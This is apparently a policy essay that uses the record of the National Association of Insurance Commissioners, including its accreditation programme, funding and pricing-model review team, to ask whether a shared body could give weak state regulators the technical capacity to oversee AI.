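# Could an Association of State Regulators Supply the Technical Capacity for AI Oversight? The Record of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners

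## State insurance regulation, the NAIC and the capacity AI oversight needs

States are writing much of the new AI law in the United States. Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress had stalled, six months after President Trump had warned states not to. Some of these laws cover AI in one industry, while others, such as the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, cover the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Under either kind of law, a state agency has to make judgments such as whether a pricing model treats customers unfairly or whether the precautions in a developer's safety document would work. A legislature can create that duty without hiring anyone able to test a model or read such a document critically.

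State insurance departments faced the same difficulty long before AI. Some are tiny, yet they supervise companies that sell nationwide and whose prices and reserves depend on mathematics that few officials can check. Their answer was the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private non-profit governed by the chief insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and five US territories. It drafts laws for states to adopt, runs shared databases and employs specialists whom a small department could not afford. Whether a similar association could help state AI regulators depends a good deal on what the NAIC has given the weaker insurance departments.

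### What an insurance department does

States regulate insurance because Congress has left it to them. In 1869 the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* that an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, which kept the federal government out. The Court reversed itself in 1944, in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association*, and for a few months general federal law threatened to displace state rules across the industry. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. Under the Act, a federal statute does not override a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to that business. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), a brief for the NAIC, invokes the Act against proposals in Congress for a moratorium on state AI rules. No comparable statute protects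 state AI laws outside insurance.

The head of an insurance department is usually called the commissioner. Voters elect 12 of the 56, according to the NAIC's *Insurance Department Resources Report* (2021). The rest are appointed, and the governor can dismiss many of them at will. The department licenses insurers and their agents, handles complaints, pursues fraud and reviews rate filings. In these filings, insurers justify their prices and include any statistical model behind them. Each state sets its own filing rules.

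Departments also conduct financial examinations, to check whether an insurer can pay its claims, and market conduct examinations, to check how it treats customers in sales, pricing and claims. Insurers generally face an audit every three to five years, or sooner if they show signs of trouble. In 2020 the departments completed 1,588 examinations of all kinds. Most examiners work on solvency; the NAIC counted 602.5 full-time equivalent financial examiners that year and 207.5 market conduct examiners. An algorithm that wrongly denies claims is a market conduct problem, so the smaller group is responsible for examining it.

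The insurance department of the state where an insurer is legally based, called its domestic regulator, leads its financial supervision. No state examines the finances of every insurer that sells there, because states rely on the domestic regulator's work for companies based elsewhere. They remain responsible for how those companies treat their residents.

Insurers now use AI in nearly all of these areas. Sonnichsen and colleagues list underwriting, pricing, claims handling, fraud detection and utilization management (a health insurer's decisions on whether a treatment is necessary). They also state the NAIC's legal position that existing insurance law applies whether a human, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision. On that view, a commissioner can start asking questions about AI without waiting for a new statute, though the commissioner would need staff to understand the answers.

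### The NAIC's members, tools and money

The NAIC dates from 1871, and its members still run it through committees that report to a plenary of all the commissioners. The NAIC's *2025 Annual Report* describes eight main committees, lettered A to H. Committee H covers innovation, cybersecurity and technology. In the plenary minutes in the NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025), commissioners or their deputies move and second each item, and nearly everything, including the budget, passes unanimously. When members disagree, each has one vote, as in a 30-to-2 vote in an accounting task force. Small departments can also hold leadership positions. North Dakota's commissioner was president in 2025, and the president-elect in late 2026 comes from Rhode Island.

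The association lacks power over companies. *Summary of Comments on the Proposed 2026 NAIC Budget* (White, Johnston and Thompson, 2025) states that it "does not possess regulatory authority and does not supervise insurers". Its technical staff help regulators who ask, but the regulators make the decisions.

The NAIC works through several instruments. A model act is a statute that the NAIC drafts, but it has no legal force until a state legislature enacts it. A model bulletin is less formal. It is a template for a notice in which a regulator tells companies how it interprets existing law, and the NAIC chose this form for AI in 2023. Examination handbooks give examiners common procedures. Accreditation uses periodic peer review to certify that a state insurance department meets common standards for supervising insurers' solvency.

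Shared staff and systems account for most of the NAIC's payroll. An insurer files its financial statements once, with a central database, and regulators can generally see them within 24 hours. Rate filings go through another shared platform, the System for Electronic Rate and Form Filing (SERFF). In August 2025 the NAIC gave a few pilot states an assistant called CLARA, which helps reviewers find language in an insurance contract and judge whether it meets the state's rules.

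The NAIC (2025) budgeted $186.3 million in operating expenses and 576 posts for 2026. Information technology accounts for 278 of the posts, and the division that supports financial and market regulation accounts for 168.5. By comparison, the state departments together planned to spend almost $1.7 billion in fiscal 2022. The proposed 2027 budget, on the NAIC's *Budget* page, would raise expenses to $204.1 million and lists AI among the growing demands on regulators.

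Very little of this money comes from the states. Member dues supply $2.6 million of the $175.2 million in operating revenue for 2026, about 1.5%. Dues follow premium volume, with a floor of $10,000 and a cap of $150,000. Wyoming's share by premium would be $3,776, so it pays the floor, while New York's would be $240,455 and it pays the cap. The larger sums come from the industry:

- $51.6 million in fees for filing financial statements with the central database
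- $37.9 million in licence fees and administrative services, much of it tied to the registry that handles agents' licences
- $36.3 million for valuing the securities that insurers hold
- $25.7 million in fees on rate filings and other transactions
- $18.0 million from publications and data products

The database fee is $30 per million dollars of premium, with a minimum of $240 and a ceiling of $544,085 for a corporate group. Because of this fee, the NAIC does not have to ask 56 governments for appropriations every year. Insurers therefore pay for much of the help their regulators get, and they monitor the cost. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade group with more than 1,300 member insurers, complained in its comments on the 2026 budget that the NAIC's net assets had grown from $130 million to $210 million in five years. White and colleagues answered that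 investment performance accounted for $57 million of the growth.

### How unevenly the states spread their specialists

At the end of 2020, insurance departments employed 10,857 full-time-equivalent staff, more than a quarter of them in Texas and California. Actuaries are the closest thing most departments have to model reviewers, and they are even more concentrated. The NAIC counted 259 below supervisory rank, 108 of them in California, New York and Texas. Thirteen states listed none, and another sixteen listed two or fewer. For car and home insurance, where examiners are most likely to encounter complicated pricing models, there were 97.5 staff actuaries nationwide, and nineteen states had none.

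| Department, end of 2020 | All staff | Life and health actuaries | Property and casualty actuaries | Market conduct examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1,450.7 | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| California | 1,416.5 | 28 | 11 | 30.5 |
| New York | 742 | 25 | 14 | 27 |
| Pennsylvania | 285 | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Michigan | 206.2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Georgia | 190 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Iowa | 122 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| North Dakota | 41 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
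| Wyoming | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts leave out supervisors, some of whom are presumably actuaries. Virginia had no staff actuaries but seven supervisors in its actuarial section, while Delaware and South Dakota listed neither staff actuaries nor actuarial supervisors. Departments also use outside staff. Delaware had 107 employees and another 131 people on contract or on loan from other agencies. Job titles also vary between states, so the counts are not fully comparable. Virginia was one of seventeen states with no market conduct examiner, but it had nineteen market conduct analysts.

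Still, a department with a zero in the table must find the skill elsewhere when it receives a difficult filing, and funding for outside help can be cut quickly. The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Insurance Administration*, an analysis of that department's proposed fiscal 2027 budget, records a $700,000 cut in back-up assistance for its life and health actuaries.

A large state can still be a low-capacity one, meaning that its regulator has few or no specialists able to evaluate the models it is meant to supervise. Georgia's regulator had more than four times as many staff as North Dakota's but half as many actuaries. States collected $29 billion from the insurance industry in 2020, many times what they spent on regulating it, but legislatures put most of the money to other uses.

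More recent figures show both small and large departments growing, with no sign of the gap closing. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's budget summary, *Insurance Department*, lists 60 posts for the department in 2025–27, up from 47, and a two-year budget of $22.5 million. The Texas department's IT budget was $19.1 million for 2025 alone. GovTech reported that the Texas department listed 81 full-time IT employees, more than North Dakota's entire staff, and wanted 14 more.

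None of this measures AI expertise directly. The NAIC sorted technical staff into network personnel, programmers and "data personnel", and none of those categories identifies people who can evaluate a machine learning system. An actuary with twenty years' experience of conventional pricing models may or may not be able to do so. State insurance departments probably have far fewer qualified AI reviewers than their already small number of actuaries.

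### Expertise, information, authority and enforcement

A department can have good actuaries and still fail to oversee a model. Perhaps the company refuses to hand over the documentation, or the law allows the practice, or the commissioner would rather not pick a fight with a large employer. Pooling does different things for each of these troubles, so it helps to ask of any shared arrangement whether it gave a weak state:

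- **expertise**, meaning people who can understand the system and find its faults
- **information**, meaning the model, its data and its results, along with whatever other states have already learned about it
- **authority**, the legal power to demand that information and to forbid or penalise what it reveals
- **enforcement**, the actual use of the power, in a refused filing, an order or a fine

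Technical capacity usually means expertise and information, together with the tools to use them. An association can supply these fairly directly, by lending a specialist or opening a database to a department that has none. Authority is harder to supply because it comes from a legislature, and an association can only draft text that the legislature may not adopt. Enforcement is harder still, because a commissioner can ignore even a damning review by a shared analyst.

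The four also depend on one another. A state with the right to demand a model's documentation will soon stop asking for it if nobody there can understand it. Without that right, even a state with skilled reviewers sees only what the company chooses to show. Expertise may also strengthen the will to act, because a regulator who is sure of the technical facts has less to fear from the company's lawyers, though this is hard to prove.

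### Why pooling should help, and how it can go wrong

The economic argument for sharing model reviews is that each review has a large fixed cost. Suppose a proper review costs *F*, and a state using a shared review spends a smaller amount *c* applying the findings to its own law and market. If *n* states work alone, they spend *nF* in total. If they share one review, they spend *F* + *nc*. With fifty states, and *c* at a tenth of *F*, sharing costs 6*F* instead of 50*F*. In practice, when states don't share, usually a few large ones do the work and the others approve the filing with little scrutiny, so sharing improves oversight in the weak states more than it saves money.

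The formula also shows that sharing saves almost nothing as *c* approaches *F*. Ohio and Oregon can rely on the same finding about whether a model's code does what the company claims. But whether a given rating factor amounts to unfair discrimination depends on each state's statute and courts, so the local work on that question stays expensive. Frontier AI looks well suited to sharing because a developer typically offers the same model everywhere, but only if state laws require similar assessments of it.

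Sharing specialists would also give them more experience, a benefit the arithmetic does not include. A specialist in a small department might see a difficult model twice a year, but on a central team the same person would see them far more often and would notice when a company tells two states different things.

The standard objection to a common pool of experts is free riding. Every state benefits from the pool, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it, and the pool ends up too small. The NAIC has largely avoided this problem by charging insurers, so a legislature unwilling to spend can withhold only a small part of the budget. But a legislature that knows help is available in Kansas City, where the NAIC keeps most of its staff, still has less reason to hire an actuary of its own. According to White and colleagues, the trade group NAMIC raised a related worry, cautioning that building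 up national expertise in data analysis and actuarial support should not concentrate activities that belong with the state regulators. Insurers have an interest in keeping the centre modest, but the concern still deserves an answer, because a department with no expertise of its own cannot tell whether the advice it receives is any good.

Reliance on other states' regulators also exposes every state to the weakest department. When forty-nine departments trust the domestic regulator to watch an insurer's finances, a lapse by that regulator can put policyholders at risk across the country, and insurers have some freedom to choose where they are based. Joint standards may also be weak if they are written so that all fifty-six regulators can accept them. The run of unanimous votes in the plenary is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with committees settling their disagreements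 beforehand.

Finally, a shared system can fail for everyone at once. An error in a common review would affect every state that relied on it, where separate reviewers might have caught it. Delays would also affect every state. Nearly every jurisdiction uses SERFF, a platform more than twenty years old, and work on its replacement entered its fifth year in 2026. A central store of confidential filings is also a target for theft.

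In June 2026 hackers broke into the NAIC's systems through a previously unknown flaw in Oracle PeopleSoft, software that the association uses mainly for internal financial reporting. Hemenway (2026), in *NAIC Says Data Taken in Hack Has Been Published Online*, reported that a group called ShinyHunters claimed responsibility for the theft, allegedly of 3.1 terabytes, and that the hackers had since posted the data. The group said the stolen data included material from SERFF and several other shared platforms, but outside experts who worked on the investigation concluded that it did not. The NAIC found no sign that the hackers had reached policyholder information or data on insurers' capital.

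The damage seems to have been limited, but the group's list of what it said it had taken named nearly everything the states keep in one place. An archive of frontier developers' unpublished safety and security documents would be a richer target. NAMIC called for a "concerted effort" to assess the concentration risk. In August, the NAIC's executive committee approved three more full-time posts and new software to bring the association's systems up to a government security standard, according to a budget revision (NAIC, 2026).

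## Accreditation of state insurance departments

The NAIC created its accreditation programme because one weak domestic regulator can endanger all the other states. The programme is the strongest way the association has found to get states to act.

### Insolvencies and the threat of federal regulation

Between 1986 and 1992, 276 insurance companies became insolvent, according to *The NAIC Accreditation Program Can Be Improved* (2001), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). The NAIC had written many model laws on solvency, but states adopted them inconsistently and the quality of supervision varied widely. In February 1990 Representative John Dingell released *Failed Promises*, a report on insurance company insolvencies, and speculation grew that the federal government would take over insurance regulation.

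The NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026) credits Dingell's February 1990 congressional report with prompting the programme, but the dates suggest that the pressure began earlier. A congressional inquiry opened in May 1988, and the NAIC started designing the programme that September. It adopted its Financial Regulation Standards in June 1989 and a formal certification system in June 1990.

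A federal takeover would have reduced every commissioner's power, so those who ran good departments had a reason to care about the weak ones. Governors and legislatures also stood to lose authority, and the NAIC needed their support to change state law. In an undated briefing paper, the NAIC calls accreditation a "key defense against federal intrusion".

Accreditation was also a fitting response to the threat from Congress, because critics there thought that states supervised insurers too weakly. Accrediting AI regulators would do much less to fend off a moratorium on state AI rules, of the kind now proposed in Congress, because a moratorium would stop competent and incompetent regulators alike.

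### How a department earns its certificate

The standards have four parts. Part A lists the laws a state must have, which for ordinary insurers numbered 22 in 2026, up from 18 in 2001. These laws give the department power to inspect a company's books, question its officers under oath, order corrective action and require capital in proportion to risk. Many of the standards require the state to enact a particular NAIC model act, as written or in a "substantially similar" form.

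Under Part B, which covers practice, a department needs enough qualified staff to analyse and examine its insurers, as well as access to specialists. Supervisors must check the work, and the department must act promptly on serious findings. Part C covers training, qualifications and the use of contractors, and Part D covers licensing new insurers and changes of ownership. The programme mainly concerns insurers that operate in more than one state.

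The review itself runs as follows, according to the NAIC's description and the more detailed workplan in the NAIC's *Accreditation Program Manual* (2025):

1. The department fills in a self-evaluation guide, and the NAIC's lawyers check the state's statutes against Part A.
2. The NAIC proposes a team of paid consultants, at least one of them a former senior regulator. A state with 20 or fewer multistate insurers gets three consultants and a state with more than 100 gets eight. The state can object to any of them.
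3. The team visits for three to five days. Its members interview staff and read case files, typically two financial analyses and one examination for each reviewer. If possible, the sample includes a healthy insurer, a troubled one and one that has failed.
4. The team makes a recommendation, and a committee of regulators from around the country votes on it in closed session. The committee can overrule the team but has to give its reasons.
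5. Accreditation lasts five years. The department updates its self-evaluation every year and has a lighter review about a year before the next full one.

The committee can also put a department on probation, or suspend or revoke its accreditation. A department that appeals a suspension keeps its full status during the appeal. The suspension becomes public only if the appeal fails or the state does not appeal by the deadline.

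The penalty for failing accreditation comes from the states' own laws. Accredited states require periodic examinations of every insurer licensed there, but their insurance departments may accept a report from another state's department if it was accredited at the time. An insurer based in an unaccredited state may therefore have to be examined again by another state.

In *Insurance Regulation*, testimony to a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf, Fogel (1993) observed that this sanction did not directly penalise the unaccredited state. The NAIC instead expected insurers to lobby their home legislatures to avoid the extra expense. The NAIC has no power over a legislature, but the states have written its committee's decisions into their statutes, and insurers have a financial reason to want those decisions to be favourable.

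### How quickly the states complied

Florida and New York received the first certificates in December 1990. Nineteen states had earned one by the end of 1992, and the total reached 32 on 6 December 1993, when ten departments received theirs, according to the announcement *NAIC Reports 32 States*. Accredited states were due to stop accepting unaccredited departments' examinations in January 1994, with some exceptions. The timing is consistent with the sanction having worked, although the NAIC had also publicly promised to accredit a substantial majority by the end of 1993. By August 2001 the programme covered 47 states and the District of Columbia. It now covers 53 jurisdictions: all fifty states, the District, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

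Legislatures moved quickly as well. By May 1993, 26 of 51 jurisdictions had enacted the NAIC's 1991 model law on examinations or something similar, according to NAIC figures that Fogel reproduced. The NAIC's 1978 model act on winding up failed insurers had reached only 29 jurisdictions after fifteen years. Deadlines seem to have mattered, since only six jurisdictions had adopted a 1991 regulation on actuarial opinions, which accreditation did not require until 1996.

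The contrast is still visible. The NAIC reported to its members in December 2025 on how many jurisdictions had taken up its recent models:

| Model law or amendment | NAIC adoption | Jurisdictions by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company act, group capital and liquidity amendments | 2020 | 48 |
| Annuity nonforfeiture law, amendments | 2020 | 33 |
| Insurance data security law | 2017 | 28 |
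| Holding company act, receivership amendments | 2021 | 27 |
| Unfair trade practices act, amendments on rebates | 2021 | 16 |
| Pet insurance act | 2022 | 16 |
| Lender-placed property insurance act | 2021 | 3 |
| Health maintenance organization act, amendments | 2020 | 2 |
| Mortgage guaranty insurance act, capital and reserve amendments | 2023 | 0 |

Only the first row is tied to accreditation, and far more jurisdictions had adopted it than any of the others. States had three more years to adopt the data security law, yet 20 fewer jurisdictions had done so. The gap might instead exist because solvency rules are easier to pass than consumer rules, since they are technical and few voters notice them. But no state had adopted the mortgage guaranty amendments, which also concern solvency, though they were only two years old and apply to a narrow line of business.

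An act's inclusion on the accreditation list doesn't guarantee that states will adopt everything related to it. An amendment becomes a requirement only after its own series of votes, and only 27 jurisdictions had adopted the receivership changes to the same holding company act. Only 26 had adopted the regulation that accompanies the group capital amendments. Some of the others may comply through an administrative practice, which the standards also accept if it achieves the same objective.

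### Whether accreditation reduced insolvencies

GAO counted 109 insolvencies from 1993 to 2000, compared with 276 from 1986 to 1992, a fall from about 39 a year to about 14. These figures do not compare accredited states with unaccredited ones or adjust for the economy. GAO wrote that several factors had probably contributed to the fall, and NAIC officials named the states' efforts on solvency, including accreditation, as one of them.

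The timing gives more reason for doubt. The Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Regulation Is About to Get Tougher* (October 1993) reported seven failures so far that year, involving $1.4 billion in assets, compared with 40 in 1991 involving $45 billion. Most of the improvement therefore came while fewer than half the states were accredited. Industry experts told the newspaper that many insurers had moved into safer investments, though some believed that the scrutiny from accreditation had also helped. States began changing their laws and procedures before their reviews, so accreditation could have had an early effect, but the figures can't separate it from a recovery that would have happened anyway.

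### What a certificate proved in the early 1990s

GAO reviewed the programme in 1991, 1992 and 1993 and was unconvinced each time. It agreed that the standards had led some states to improve, but objected mainly that a certificate did not distinguish effective regulators from ineffective ones.

Part of the trouble was the phrase "substantially similar". All the accredited states had laws that differed from the NAIC's models, and for most of the standards the NAIC had no criteria for deciding which differences mattered. The dispute over insurers' dividends illustrates the problem. After Baldwin-United failed, its parent company having drained its insurance subsidiaries to pay its own debts, the NAIC tightened its model act in 1986. A life insurer would need permission to pay its parent more than the *lesser* of 10% of its surplus and its net gain from operations, where the old rule had used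 the *greater*. For an insurer with a surplus of $100 million and a gain of $25 million, this lowered the limit from $25 million to $10 million.

In October 1991 the NAIC ruled that states had to adopt the stricter wording exactly. Insurers, legislators and some regulators protested, and in April 1993, 29 states still did not comply, 11 of them already accredited. The NAIC backed down and accepted eight alternatives. Fogel reported that after the NAIC lowered this national minimum, six states that had met the strict rule adopted, or considered adopting, the weaker one.

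The reviews of actual supervision were lenient too. In seven of the ten states accredited in 1992, the review teams' own papers indicated that examiners generally did not follow the NAIC's handbook in areas crucial to solvency. Some did not test insurers' reserves properly. Others relied on unverified company data or on outside auditors whose work they had not assessed. The NAIC accredited Iowa in 1991 and Texas, North Dakota and Minnesota in 1992 on condition that they pass another full visit within a year, but it announced all four as fully accredited without disclosing the condition.

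The NAIC defended its secrecy in a January 1993 letter to GAO, arguing that naming states would embarrass them needlessly, discourage them from taking part and tempt reviewers to censor their reports. These are real risks for a voluntary programme. GAO replied that the NAIC was presenting accreditation to the public as proof of a minimum level of competence, so the public should be able to learn the basis for it. The committee still discusses individual states in closed session.

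New York lost its accreditation in March 1993, a little over two years after receiving it, because the annual review found that its legislature had declined to pass laws the NAIC required. By GAO's later account, two laws were missing. At the same meeting, the committee considered withdrawing accreditation from Florida and Wisconsin but left both in place. It kept no minutes, so GAO could not establish why. A missing law is easy to verify and hard to explain away, whereas judging the quality of examinations is more subjective. Departments with documented weaknesses in their examinations kept their accreditation.

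Fogel also doubted that the programme could last, because legislators and regulators were growing tired of its demands and the NAIC could not compel them. That forecast was wrong, as every state now takes part, but the warning about weak examinations proved much more accurate.

### The Frankel fraud

In 1991 an entity called Thunor Trust bought Franklin American Life, a small and financially weak insurer in Tennessee. By 1999 it had bought six more insurers, based in five other states. According to GAO's *Scandal Highlights Need for Strengthened Regulatory Oversight* (2000), Martin Frankel was behind the trust. The Securities and Exchange Commission permanently barred him from the securities industry in 1992, and he was under indictment when the report appeared.

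Shortly after each purchase, the acquired insurer sold its assets and sent the money to a brokerage that was supposed to buy government bonds. Frankel allegedly ran a bogus version of that brokerage from his mansion in Connecticut. It sent the insurers monthly statements of profitable trades that never took place, and about $200 million disappeared.

Tennessee and Mississippi, the home states of four of the seven insurers, both earned accreditation in late 1994, while the fraud was under way. In 1996 Tennessee examined Franklin American's investments specifically and still missed the theft. An examination that began in late 1998 found it, and a contract examiner told the department in February 1999. The department did not take control of the company until Mississippi's regulators raised concerns in May. By then another $50 million was missing from other insurers and Frankel had fled the country.

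A determined fraudster can deceive an accredited department. The reviews that followed the fraud are harder to excuse, because by then everybody knew what had happened. In February 2000 the review team in Tennessee gave the department 4.24 out of 5 for reporting serious findings and 1.54 for acting on them. These were two of eight equally weighted scores in the financial analysis section, and a state needed an average of 3.0 to pass. Tennessee averaged 2.98, so a score of about 1.7 for action would have been enough to pass. Three of the five reviewers had individually given the section a passing average. The NAIC suspended the state's accreditation in March and restored it in September.

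Mississippi's insurance department passed its accreditation review in December 2000. Its analysts had failed for years to notice that an insurer's assets were missing, yet the review team's leader wrote that the files showed "no serious failing in regulatory duties and responsibilities". In Tennessee, state auditors spent about a year on their own investigation of the insurance department and found a "gross regulatory breakdown".

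GAO traced much of this to the design of the reviews:

- Reviewers concentrated on the latest examination, so Tennessee got good marks for the one that uncovered the theft and lost little for the earlier ones that had missed it.
- If the sample contained no serious findings to report or act on, the department automatically received 4 out of 5 for both.
- Visits lasted a week or less, with four or five reviewers, whatever the size of the department or its known problems.
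- No standard tested how well a department vetted people who wanted to buy an insurer, which is where closer questions might have stopped Frankel at the outset.

GAO also objected that commissioners wrote the standards, ran the departments under review and decided who passed. By July 2001 the committee had considered 99 reviews and suspended two states, Tennessee and Washington, as a result. West Virginia lost its accreditation for failing to undergo its review on time.

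### The NAIC's replies and later reforms

The NAIC answered that no system can guarantee immediate detection of deliberate fraud, and that a department's handling of one company is weak evidence of how well it supervises insurers overall. GAO accepted the first point but noted that this fraud had lasted nearly eight years despite repeated warning signs. It answered the second by pointing out that three of the failed companies were in Mississippi alone and that both states had admitted to systemic weaknesses.

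The association moved to require safeguards over who holds an insurer's assets, and it set up a shared database of applications to buy insurers. It also told review teams to check whether state departments used investment specialists and promptly warned other states. Some of GAO's criticisms have shaped the present rules. The size of a review team now depends on the number of insurers, reviewers sample earlier examinations, and a single standard covers both reporting a serious problem and acting on it.

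Other changes took much longer. Part D now covers the vetting of buyers, but under the 2025 manual only filings received after 1 January 2022 can count towards a team's recommendation. That date is two decades after GAO described the gap. States can still object to reviewers, and regulators still judge one another's departments.

The latest reforms concern contractors and staff turnover. In August 2025 the NAIC released proposals on contractors for public comment, according to a meeting summary by the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars (2025). The accreditation committee adopted revisions in December. Departments now need processes for considering contractors' conflicts of interest and for ensuring that contractors protect confidential data. Each year they must also report who joined their solvency staff, who left, why they left and how long they had served. The staffing reports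 could be the most useful change for small departments, whose competence may depend on one or two people. The contractor rules would be just as relevant to AI, because an outside expert hired by a state may well also work for the companies it oversees.

### Why accreditation leaves out the treatment of customers

Accreditation has never covered market conduct. In 2003 GAO urged the NAIC to develop common standards for a market oversight programme covering all states, according to PropertyCasualty360's *GAO Says NAIC Lacks Conduct Review Standards* (2003). The NAIC has a working group on certifying market regulation, but the 2026 accreditation standards still do not address market conduct. The exclusion is built into the procedure for adding standards, because anyone who proposes one must explain how it relates directly to solvency.

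The focus on solvency is partly historical, since insolvencies had angered Congress. The more lasting reason is probably that states rely on one another to oversee solvency but not conduct. An insurer has one balance sheet, so a report on its finances is useful in every state, and other states can credibly threaten to reject reports from a department that does poor work. A market conduct examination covers only whether a company obeyed one state's rules. Other states have less use for the findings, so refusing to accept them would put less pressure on the department.

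Accreditation does not cover most of the harm that AI could do in insurance. An insurer whose model wrongly denies claims or overcharges some customers may be in excellent financial health. A department could be accredited without having anyone able to investigate such a model. Wyoming, which had no staff actuaries and no market conduct examiners at the end of 2020, is on the current list of accredited departments.

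Accreditation could cover AI where it affects an insurer's solvency, such as when the insurer uses a model to set its reserves. For other uses of AI, states would first need a task they rely on one another to perform, which might be a shared technical test of each model. States could then agree to accept tests only from accredited departments, which would recreate the pressure that led legislatures to meet accreditation standards in the 1990s.

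Timing would be a problem because a new law takes at least four years to become an accreditation requirement, though three quarters of the committee can vote to seek a faster route. Standards for staffing and procedure do not have this waiting period, so a requirement to have access to AI specialists could take effect much sooner than a requirement to pass an AI statute.

### What weak departments gained

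Accreditation had its largest effect on state insurance departments' legal authority. States that might otherwise never have enacted the NAIC's model laws did so, and even the smallest department can now demand an insurer's books and order it to take corrective action. The dividend dispute shows that the companies whose lobbying helps pass these laws will also lobby to weaken them.

Departments also gained information, mostly examination reports they could trust enough to use. The sharing of confidential warnings developed more slowly. In 2001 a state could meet the standard by having the legal power to share them and a written policy, without evidence that it had ever shared any. Under the current standard, states are expected to demonstrate that they are willing to share them.

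Accreditation has a good record on expertise, but only in solvency. State departments employed 165 financial analysts in 1990 and 471 in 2000, and NAIC officials credited accreditation with improvements in financial analysis over that period. More than 1,900 regulators attended the association's training programmes in 2000. Accreditation creates demand for specialists, but each department has to find its own and can use outsiders to meet the standard.

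Accreditation improved enforcement the least. The 2026 standards call for managers with the "ability and willingness to take action", but reviewers can judge willingness only from files, often years later. Departments are also free to reject the NAIC's recommendations.

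## The NAIC team that reviews insurers' pricing models

Accreditation requires a department to have access to specialists but leaves the department to find them. For car and home insurance prices, the NAIC lends states its own specialists. Its Rate Model Review Team, the closest thing the NAIC has to a shared unit for evaluating AI, examines the statistical models that insurers file with the states. Any state that has signed a standard contract can request a free review, and the other signatories can read the report.

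### How a pricing model works

Insurers' standard pricing tool is the generalized linear model (GLM). A typical GLM for car insurance starts with a base cost and multiplies it by a factor, called a relativity, for each trait of the driver or car. Here is an invented example:

| Trait | Relativity | Coefficient | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base cost | – | 6.215 | $500 |
| Driver aged 20 | 1.80 | 0.588 | $900 |
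| One earlier claim | 1.25 | 0.223 | $1,125 |
| Good score from a driving-tracker app | 0.80 | −0.223 | $900 |

The final $900 is the model's estimate of what this driver's claims will cost in a year, before the insurer adds its expenses and profit. The software fits the coefficients to past claims. For this driver, the coefficients add up to 6.803, the natural logarithm of the expected cost, and *e* to the power of 6.803 is about 900. Actuaries call this a log link, and it is why the relativities multiply. Under an identity link, each trait would add or subtract a fixed number of dollars.

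Anyone with a calculator can confirm the $900, but judging whether 1.25 is the right factor for an earlier claim is much harder. If the insurer had filed 1.50, the expected cost would be $1,080, and the arithmetic would still be correct.

In *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?*, Perez and Kloese (2026), two of the team's actuaries, built a fake filing that shows how much a reviewer has to catch. They simulated a million insurance records in which twelve traits affected the cost of claims, then added 100 variables of random noise. The fictional insurer's GLM kept three of the noise variables, which they relabelled as recent purchases of a Fender guitar, Coldplay tickets and a seminar for actuaries. The 40-page filing had 30 faults.

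The insurer defended its choice of variables with p-values. A p-value is the probability of finding a pattern at least as strong as the one in the data if the variable had no real effect, and 0.05 is a common cut-off. At that cut-off, about five out of 100 useless variables should pass by luck. The Coldplay tickets and the seminar passed all three of the statistical tests that Perez and Kloese listed. The only sign of a problem was that they had no sensible connection with car accidents. The insurer's explanation was that people who buy Coldplay tickets often make poor decisions. Because useless variables can pass by luck, a reviewer has to ask how many variables the insurer tried at the start, a number missing from the filing.

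The insurer also checked its predictions against the same records it had used to fit the model, which makes almost any model look good. It had no purchase data for about 30% of customers, so it charged them as though they had all bought Coldplay tickets. For some insurance scores, it proposed factors much higher than the model indicated. The guitar variable was easy to miss because it was named "New_Fender".

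A department without a modelling actuary could read such a filing in full and approve it. Real filings can run to thousands of pages.

### From a working group to a manual

In early 2018 an NAIC working group on big data was developing a proposal to help states review complex models for car and home insurance, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Report 2018 Spring National Meeting* (2018). The NAIC's draft *Model Review Manual* (2025), released for comment in June 2025, reports that in April 2018 the executive committee asked the NAIC's management to find out what skills and how many people this would take, and that management recommended building up expertise gradually.

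The NAIC started this work in 2019 with the actuaries, lawyers and IT staff it already had. They drafted a contract for states to sign, designed a review process with a consulting actuary and created a database where regulators could confidentially share reviews.

The white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* gives reviewers guidance on what to look for. The NAIC's property and casualty committee adopted it in December 2020, as JD Supra reported, and the full membership did so in spring 2021, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Report* (2021). The regulators' actuarial task force has since added appendices for other types of model. For example, the NAIC's *Appendix B-RGLM* covers regularized GLMs, which shrink coefficients that have little support in the data.

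The team worked for about six years without an adopted manual. After the comment period, a small group led by an Arizona regulator revised the draft, and the task force adopted it on 4 November 2025 with one abstention, according to the minutes in the NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025). The procedures and limits described below come from the June draft, so some details may have changed.

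### One filing, from checklist to decision

When an insurer files a new generalized linear model (GLM) in a state that has signed the contract, the state's reviewer starts with the NAIC's checklist and collects any missing documents from the insurer. The checklist separates what the team needs for a full report from what it needs only sometimes. Insurers must give a rational explanation for each variable, supply sample records with the names removed, and promise to keep the modelling data for at least seven years. Other checklists cover tree-based models, penalized regressions and neural networks.

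Next the reviewer searches the database to see whether the team or another state has already examined the model. If nobody has, the state sends the team a request. The team looks at how complicated the model is and whether the paperwork is complete, and replies within two business days with a date it can finish by. The state can accept the date or withdraw the request.

The team sends the state a confidential report and puts a copy in the database. The state then writes its own "objections", which are compliance questions that the insurer must answer. When the answers arrive, the team reviews them and aims to finish within 30 days. If important questions remain open, the state arranges a call with the insurer. The state alone decides what to do about the filing.

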